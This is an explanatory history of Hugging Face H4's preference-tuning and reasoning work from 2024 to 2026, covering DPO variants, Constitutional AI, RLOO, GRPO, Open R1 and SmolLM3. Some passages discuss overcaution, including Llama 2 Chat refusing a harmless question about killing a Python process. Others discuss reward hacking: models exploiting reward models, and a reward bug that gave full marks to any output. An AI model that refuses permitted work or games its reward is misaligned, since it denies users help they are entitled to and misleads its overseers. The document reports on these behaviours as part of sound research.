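By the end of 2023 researchers had proposed several replacements for the DPO loss, and in January 2024 H4 compared two of them with the original. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Google DeepMind, addresses the overfitting that Zephyr had shown. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, so when the labels never disagree, the model has a reason to widen the gap without limit. IPO sets a target for the gap:

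loss = ( log [π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5. If the gap reaches 10 during training, DPO still trains the model to widen it, while IPO trains the model to narrow it.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does away with pairs. Each answer needs only a label of good or bad, which is cheaper to collect, for instance from a thumbs-up button. The loss for a good answer is

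loss = 1 − σ( β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − z )

where z is β times the average KL divergence between the model and its frozen copy. For a bad answer the two terms inside σ swap places. The model therefore learns to raise good answers, and lower bad ones, relative to how far it has drifted overall. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

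H4 tested the three losses on two 7B chat models, as *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes. The team trained Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback, and OpenHermes-2.5 on preference data built from the OpenOrca dataset. It kept the learning rate fixed and tried ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), for a total of 60 runs. It ran KTO on the same paired data as the other losses, so the comparison didn't test KTO's main advantage, which is that it can learn from unpaired data.

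No loss function was best in every setting. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reported that on MT-Bench, IPO did well with Zephyr's SFT model but not with OpenHermes, and it called the evidence for IPO inconclusive. It added that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, had responded to criticism of DPO by proposing changes to the original loss.

Argilla also warned readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy" in the released one. The problem seems to have been answer length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a gap of 5 means a shift of 0.25 per token in a 20-token answer but only 0.01 in a 500-token one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now specifies that IPO uses length-normalized log-probabilities, which average over the tokens and make the target comparable across answers. DPO has no fixed target, so the choice affects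 it less. A single line of code can thus change the result of a published comparison of algorithms, and H4's open scripts made such errors easier for outsiders to spot.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) independently compared alignment methods at Arizona State University, starting from the same SFT model and UltraFeedback pairs as H4. They found KTO best on MT-Bench and on every academic test except MMLU. All the methods lowered the MMLU score slightly, from 60.9 to between 59.1 and 59.9. DPO and IPO produced poor chat models when used without SFT, as H4 had found for DPO, but KTO without SFT came close to the SFT model's MT-Bench score.

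Their most useful result for anyone running the recipe was that every method did best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 training pairs, far fewer than the roughly 60,000 that H4 used. They suggested that SFT had already achieved much of the alignment.

H4 and the Arizona State group used the same model and dataset but disagreed about the best loss, so the differences between losses are probably smaller than the effects of tuning and benchmark noise. Lambert had similarly written in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that data, tools and evaluation limited open RLHF more than the choice of optimizer did. Tunstall and Beeching's practical advice in *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* is consistent with this view. They recommended trying β from 0.01 to 1, using a learning rate about 100 times smaller than for SFT, and not assuming that the best SFT model will become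 the best DPO model.

In March 2024, H4 extended the Zephyr series with Zephyr 7B Gemma, which applied AI feedback to Google's Gemma 7B. Zephyr 141B followed in April as a joint project with Argilla and the Korean university KAIST. It was trained by using ORPO on Mixtral 8x22B, which activates only about 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters for each token. ORPO adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, so it needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a frozen copy of the model in memory.

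### The cost of filtering out refusals

None of these comparisons measured harm. H4 had filtered replies such as "I do not have emotions" out of Zephyr's SFT data and added no safety training afterwards. Hugging Face acknowledged on Zephyr's model card that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" had raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but had also made it likely to produce problematic text when prompted to do so.

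Ivison and colleagues measured this with ToxiGen, which uses prompts about minority groups to provoke hateful text. The score is the share of outputs that are toxic.

| Model | Base model | SFT data | Preference tuning | Toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr beta | Mistral 7B | UltraChat, filtered | DPO on UltraFeedback | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 with the first Tülu mix | Llama 2 7B | Tülu mix, version 1 | none | 39.9 |
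| Llama 2 with ShareGPT | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | none | 12.6 |
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 7B | Tülu mix, version 2 | none | 7.0 |
| Tülu 2+DPO | Llama 2 7B | Tülu mix, version 2 | DPO on UltraFeedback | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 7B | Meta's own | RLHF, human feedback | 0.0 |

Zephyr and Tülu 2+DPO were trained on largely the same preference data with nearly the same settings, so DPO on that data cannot by itself explain the gap between their ToxiGen scores of 64.0% and 0.5%. In Tülu 2, DPO lowered toxicity. The three Llama 2 models without preference tuning share a base model but range from 7.0% to 39.9%, which shows how much SFT data matters. Lambert attributed Zephyr's high score to the filtering. That is plausible, but Zephyr also had a different base model, and nobody published a ToxiGen score for Zephyr trained with the refusals left in.

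Lambert did not think the score called for changing the model. He argued in Interconnects that any ToxiGen score should be fine for raw weights, and that developers should add suitable filters to the service people use. He considered a score below 0.5% almost surely a sign of too much filtering, since even OpenAI's cautious models did not score that low. Users had ridiculed Llama 2 Chat for excessive refusals, including a well-known refusal of a question about "killing" a Python process, which means stopping a program. A developer who wants a model for fiction or for research on hate speech can add restrictions to an unrestricted model more easily than remove them from a cautious one. Refusals in open weights also offer limited protection, because a determined user can remove them by fine-tuning the model again.

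Lambert's argument depends on somebody running the service, so it is stronger for a laboratory that hosts its own model than for a public download with a permissive licence. H4 published Zephyr's weights for anyone to download, without the filter Lambert wanted, and many people who put a 7B model into a product have no safety team to build one. Their only safeguard is the model's default behaviour. Built-in refusals do little to stop deliberate misuse but a good deal to prevent accidents, such as a homework helper answering a child's question with instructions for something dangerous.

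In Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert described how preference pairs can teach a model to refuse requests it should not fulfil without also refusing those that only sound dangerous. For the first kind of request, the refusal is the chosen answer. For the second, developers can make the refusal the rejected answer. Zephyr's recipe had not included such pairs.

### Constitutional AI with an open model

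H4 published its technical reply, *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, on 1 February 2024. Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, so developers don't need to pay people to label harmful text. H4 presented it as a way for developers to choose their own values, and gave the example of a children's tutor that should not write scam emails.

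The team took about 42,600 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, many of them meant to provoke bad answers, and gave them to Mistral 7B Instruct, a helpful model with few safeguards. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, critiqued it against one of Anthropic's principles and revised it. The team turned half of the results into 21,300 SFT examples, each pairing a prompt with its revised answer, and the other half into 21,300 preference pairs, with the revised answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one.

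Generating this much text required llm-swarm, a tool that H4 also released. It starts many copies of a model on a computing cluster, sends each request to the copy with the fewest open connections, and shuts the copies down when the job ends so that no GPUs sit idle.

The small model sometimes missed harmful content when critiquing responses, and it often began a revision with a phrase such as "sure, here is a revised response", which the trained model would have learned to copy. H4 added worked examples to the prompt to reduce this. One example replaces a list of pranks to play on a boss, some of which amount to fraud, with a warning that pranks can cause harm. The revision doesn't suggest any harmless pranks.

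H4 then trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat and the revised answers, and ran DPO on the UltraFeedback and harmlessness pairs together. It tested the result on ten held-out prompts, including requests for ways to steal a neighbour's pet and ruin somebody's reputation. The new model gave acceptable answers to all ten. A baseline trained without the constitutional data gave acceptable answers to five, and to only four when H4 added a safety instruction to its prompt. The new model also resisted a common jailbreak prompt better than the baseline, though far from perfectly.

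Ten prompts are a weak test. The improvement is probably real, because chance would rarely put all five failures on the baseline. But a model that handles only three quarters of such requests properly would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The prompts also came from the same dataset as the training examples, and H4 called its own review of the answers "vibes based". H4 reported no ToxiGen score comparable to Zephyr's 64.0%.

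The model trained only with SFT did exactly as well as the one also trained with DPO, on both the plain prompts and the jailbreak. Imitating the revised answers was enough to produce the improvement, and training on the preference pairs added no measurable benefit on this test.

H4 found no clear loss of helpfulness from the constitutional data. Mixing in 15% of it raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. (Hugging Face put the 15% at 32,000 examples, but its own row counts imply about 3,200.) The team suspected that the score rose because the new model had copied Mistral 7B Instruct's good writing. MT-Bench covers only ordinary tasks, so its scores are a poor measure of excessive refusal. In H4's harmlessness pairs, the revised answer is always the preferred one, so none of them trains the model to help with a request that only sounds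 dangerous.

A second experiment showed how much the outcome depends on the principles. H4 rewrote two of them to ask for humour, imitating xAI's chatbot Grok. The resulting models did about as well on the ten prompts, but the training data had new faults. Asked for the "Hispanic Word of the Day", a harmless request, the model that wrote the data replied with an insult. Asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a shop, it mocked the question and then recommended night, when fewer people are around. H4 found that DPO had made the finished model too snarky and advised people to use the SFT version.

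## From preference tuning to reinforcement learning and reasoning (2024 to 2026)

DPO and its relatives usually learn from answers collected before training began. PPO learns from answers the model has just written, so it can correct the mistakes the model is making now, but few people outside the large laboratories could get it to work. While H4 was publishing DPO recipes, TRL's developers tried to find out why. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), they set out to reproduce OpenAI's original RLHF code from 2019, match its learning curves and list the engineering details that mattered. One was a slight difference in how PyTorch and the older TensorFlow library implement Adam, the standard optimizer, which made the early updates more aggressive. A follow-up in 2024 covered OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Shengyi Huang, who worked on both,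 also co-wrote the handbook, but the reproductions belonged to TRL, not H4.

### Cheaper reinforcement learning

PPO was also expensive. It keeps four models in memory: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward, so that PPO can tell whether an answer did better than expected. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed doing without the value model. Their method, which they developed at the AI company Cohere, is called RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. For *k* answers,

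advantage of answer i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

where R_i is the reward model's score for answer *i*, less the KL penalty. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8:

| Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| 5 | 3.67 | +1.33 |
| 8 | 2.67 | +5.33 |

Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely, in proportion to their advantages. RLOO treats a whole answer as one action, so every token in it has the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token.

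TRL added RLOO in June 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. On a summarization task, GPT-4 judged the larger model's summaries better than the reference summaries 78.7% of the time; the best result in Ahmadian and colleagues' paper was 77.9%. The smaller model's win rate rose from 21.3% after SFT to 40.1% after RLOO.

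RLOO also had a numerical problem. TRL ran it with PPO's loss, which ignores an update if the probability of what the model wrote appears to have changed by more than 20% since generation. In a common 16-bit number format, the generation and training steps compute slightly different probabilities even when the model has not changed. TRL's developers found that this discarded about 3% of each batch with PPO but 20 to 40% with RLOO, because RLOO compares whole answers and the small differences add up. Their worked example exaggerates the effect. It shows an answer's probability changing by a factor of 12, but it counts ten tokens from generation and only nine from training. With the same nine tokens in both, the factor is about 0.98, which is within the limit.

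### Answers that a program can check

RLOO reduced the computation needed for reinforcement learning, but it still depended on a reward model, and GPT-4 still judged the result. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, a program can both provide the reward and judge the result. Wolfe's *GRPO++* distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model. A rule that compares final answers does not favour long or confident writing, but it is of little use for judging a poem or advice.

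Members of H4 first worked on mathematics at scale with Numina, a non-profit that collects mathematical problems and solutions. In July 2024 their joint team, which included Tunstall and Beeching, won the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad by solving 29 of 50 hidden problems. The team fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B without reinforcement learning, first on written solutions and then on solutions that mixed reasoning with Python code. In the contest, the model wrote dozens of solutions to each problem, ran the code in them and used the output to continue. The team submitted the most common final answer.

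In December 2024 H4 published *Scaling Test-Time Compute with Open Models*, which examined whether a small model can make up for its size by using more computation on each question. The simplest method samples many complete solutions and picks the one that a reward model scores highest. H4 used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and so also allows beam search. In beam search, the model writes several possible next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the best scores and continues from those. Beam search tends to end with near-copies of one solution, so H4 added a version that divides the search into trees and explores each independently.

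On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 outscored the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 respectively, when the larger models answered only once. The comparison favors the small models because the reward model, which had to process every step, also had 8 billion parameters, so the "1B" system was larger than the 8B model it beat. The study showed that small models often produce a correct solution among many attempts, and that a good enough scorer can find it.

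### Open R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 performed about as well as the best American models. DeepSeek published the weights and a report on its methods. Neowin's *Hugging Face wants to make DeepSeek R1 fully open by filling closed source gaps* explained that the company did not release the training data or code. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported that Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers leading Hugging Face's response, disputed DeepSeek's description of R1 as open source.

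That response was Open R1, a project to rebuild the missing parts in public. It drew on several Hugging Face teams and outside volunteers, and published under its own name, although Tunstall and Beeching of H4 did much of the work. The README of Hugging Face's *Open R1* sets out three steps:

1. Have R1 write solutions to many problems, and fine-tune small models on them, as DeepSeek had done for its "R1-Distill" models.
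2. Reproduce R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model.
3. Take a base model through the full sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero attracted the most scientific interest. According to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, it showed that large-scale reinforcement learning can produce step-by-step reasoning without prior SFT.

The team first checked that it could measure DeepSeek's models correctly. In the first update, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, all six distilled models scored within 3.3 points of DeepSeek's own MATH-500 results. Generating data from R1 was harder because the model needs two servers of eight H100 GPUs each and its answers average 6,000 tokens. Two servers had enough memory left over for only eight requests at a time, while four had enough for 32.

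To build its main mathematics dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, the team used 512 H100s to generate at least two R1 solutions to each of 400,000 problems from a new version of Numina's collection, about 800,000 solutions in all. A program called Math-Verify extracted the final answer from each solution and compared it with the recorded one, allowing for different ways of writing the same expression. It found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Some of the others had failed only because the program could not read an answer, so the team used Llama 3.3 70B to compare the final answers for part of the rejected set and recovered 28,000 problems.

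The second update, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), reports that a 7B model trained on the better-performing part of this data matched DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. The two tied on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, and the new model was one point behind on MATH-500. On AIME 2024 it scored 36.7% against 43.3%, a difference of only two of 30 problems on a very noisy test. DeepSeek had reported 55.5% for DeepSeek's model on that test, and Hugging Face later measured it at 50.8% by averaging 64 attempts per problem.

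To test how much checking solutions mattered, the team compared six ways of filtering 200,000 of them in March, according to the third update to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025). After 40 training steps, a model trained on the most strictly checked data scored 0.72 on MATH-500, compared with 0.61 for one trained on everything. The gap then narrowed, and the unfiltered data stayed competitive even though much of it had failed the checks. Long reasoning can evidently teach a model useful habits even if it ends in a wrong answer. The strict filter also left only 71,200 examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

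Programs are harder to check than numerical answers. The public copies of problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, include only the shorter test cases. R1's solutions to seven problems passed every public test, but all seven failed when the team submitted them to the website. The team therefore turned to the International Olympiad in Informatics, which publishes its full tests.

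The team fine-tuned OlympicCoder, a pair of 7B and 32B models, on R1's solutions to Codeforces problems. Both did well on the 2024 Olympiad, and the 32B model beat R1 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, but no model the team tested scored high enough for a bronze medal.

### What Open R1 finished

On 26 May 2025 the team released Mixture-of-Thoughts, 350,000 checked R1 solutions in mathematics, coding and science, and declared step 1 complete. The model that supported this claim was OpenR1-Distill-7B, which the team trained by SFT alone, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek's. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* gives the results:

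| Benchmark (% correct) | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The new model is level or slightly ahead on three tests and clearly behind on MATH-500, by the equivalent of about 22 problems. These results are close enough to call the step a success, and anyone can repeat it because the data, code and settings are public. DeepSeek never released the 600,000 reasoning examples it used.

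Step 2 went less smoothly. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek algorithm that TRL had added within days of the project's launch. Diehl describes the method in *Training with GRPOTrainer*. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a rule scores them, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. For the rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8 above, the average is 4, so the differences are −3, −2, 1 and 4. Each is three quarters of the RLOO advantage. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

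Tunstall kept a public logbook of these runs in April 2025 under his username, in lewtun's *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025). In the first entry, he reports a serious bug in the reward program. When the correct answer was written in plain text, such as "6", the program could not read it and gave the model full marks, whatever the model had written.

The runs were still unstable after the bug was fixed. Midway through training, answers became longer and longer. One began as an orderly solution to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups and turned into a long string of word fragments. Ignoring answers that ran past the length limit helped, as did reducing the weight of the formatting reward. To Tunstall's surprise, removing the KL penalty also made training more stable. StackLLaMA had relied on that penalty to stop its model from exploiting the reward model. A rule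 that checks the final answer is harder to exploit, which may be why the penalty was less necessary here.

A different problem then appeared in one run, where rewards on the training problems kept rising while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved at first and then fell. Removing the easier problems reduced the decline. In an early run on another group's competition mathematics dataset, rewards and test scores rose together. Badly chosen training problems can lower test scores even when every answer is rewarded correctly.

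In March the team had written that the main pieces for steps 1 and 2 were in place, but in May 2026 the README still marked only step 1 as complete, and its newest entry was a year old. Others did reproduce the second step. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, from the Chinese company StepFun, reported better results than DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style 32B model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, using the same base model and a tenth of the training steps.

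### SmolLM3 and the place of preference tuning

The handbook's recipes had meanwhile moved to smaller models. A separate Hugging Face team, Hugging Face Smol Models Research, builds the SmolLM family, whose models are small enough to run on ordinary devices. The handbook added recipes for the first two generations of SmolLM chat models in August and November 2024. The recipe for the third, SmolLM3, followed on 24 July 2025, according to a copy of the handbook's news list in *alignment-handbook*, a page on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Tunstall, Beeching and three other handbook authors are among SmolLM3's 23 authors.

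SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and can answer directly or reason first, depending on a setting in the prompt. After pretraining on about 11 trillion tokens, it went through five more stages, which Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | Extend the text it can take in from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Reasoning mid-training | 35 billion tokens, four passes | Teach step-by-step reasoning in general |
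| SFT | 1.8 billion tokens, four passes | Teach both ways of answering, and the use of tools |
| Preference tuning | Pairs from Tülu 3 and from two Qwen3 models | Improve the answers in both modes |
| Merging | None | Restore performance on long texts |

Some subjects had no public examples with reasoning, so the team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B write them for SFT. For the reasoning preference pairs, the team skipped ratings and used Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, assuming the larger model would nearly always do better. Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3 a few months later.

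For preference tuning the team replaced DPO with anchored preference optimization (APO), which it found more stable. Writing r for β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, one version, APO-zero, uses

loss = 1 − σ(r_chosen) + σ(r_rejected)

The first part of the APO-zero loss falls only if the chosen answer becomes more likely. In Zephyr's training, DPO had made both the chosen and rejected answers less likely. DPO gives the same loss if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 8, or if they fall by 5 and 15 respectively. With β at 0.1, APO-zero gives a loss of 0.76 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

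Preference tuning raised scores in mathematics, science, coding, chat and other areas, but the model had become worse at handling long texts. The team traced this mainly to the reasoning stage, though the preference data, limited to 24,000 tokens, also contributed. To fix it, they averaged several preference-tuned versions of the model and mixed the result with an earlier version that still handled long texts well, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. This restored the base model's score on RULER, a long-text benchmark, without further training.

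When the finished SmolLM3 reasoned before answering, its score rose from 9.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 and from 15.2% to 30.0% on LiveCodeBench. SmolLM3 itself was not trained with reinforcement learning. Its recipe still resembled Zephyr's, with SFT followed by training on preference pairs that other models supplied, but it added a long reasoning stage at the start. The team called the preference stage "model alignment", but its announcement reported gains in ability and gave no results for harmful answers or excessive refusals.

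Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, published in October 2025, describes problems in training the model, including loss spikes and a bug in how the software divided it across GPUs. Hugging Face also teaches these methods in its free smol-course. In the copy of the course outline on Ecosyste.ms, preference alignment is the third unit, after instruction tuning and evaluation.

### H4, TRL and the handbook in 2026

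TRL had reached version 1.9 by July 2026, and its documentation still included Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*. Newer work on TRL concerns agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a calculator while they work on a task. Since late 2025, TRL's GRPO trainer has let a model use tools during training. The tool's output becomes part of the text the model reads, but the loss excludes those tokens because the model did not write them. TRL also works with OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025 as a shared format for the simulated environments in which agents practise.

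The handbook has changed much less, and SmolLM3's recipe appears to be its last. In May 2026, beam's tracking page *huggingface/alignment-handbook* listed the repository with 5,600 stars and labelled it "dying" based on recent activity. The page also showed a code change from about a month earlier, so someone was still maintaining the repository.

The name H4 seems to have fallen out of use, though the team's members kept working under other names. SmolLM3's announcement does not mention H4. In September 2025, the Hugging Face organization page for the *H4 Alignment Handbook* listed three members, including Tunstall and Beeching, and five models, the newest from January 2024. Hugging Face says its researchers work in small teams, typically of fewer than four people, who share a cluster of 768 H100s. The company lists the handbook among its educational material.
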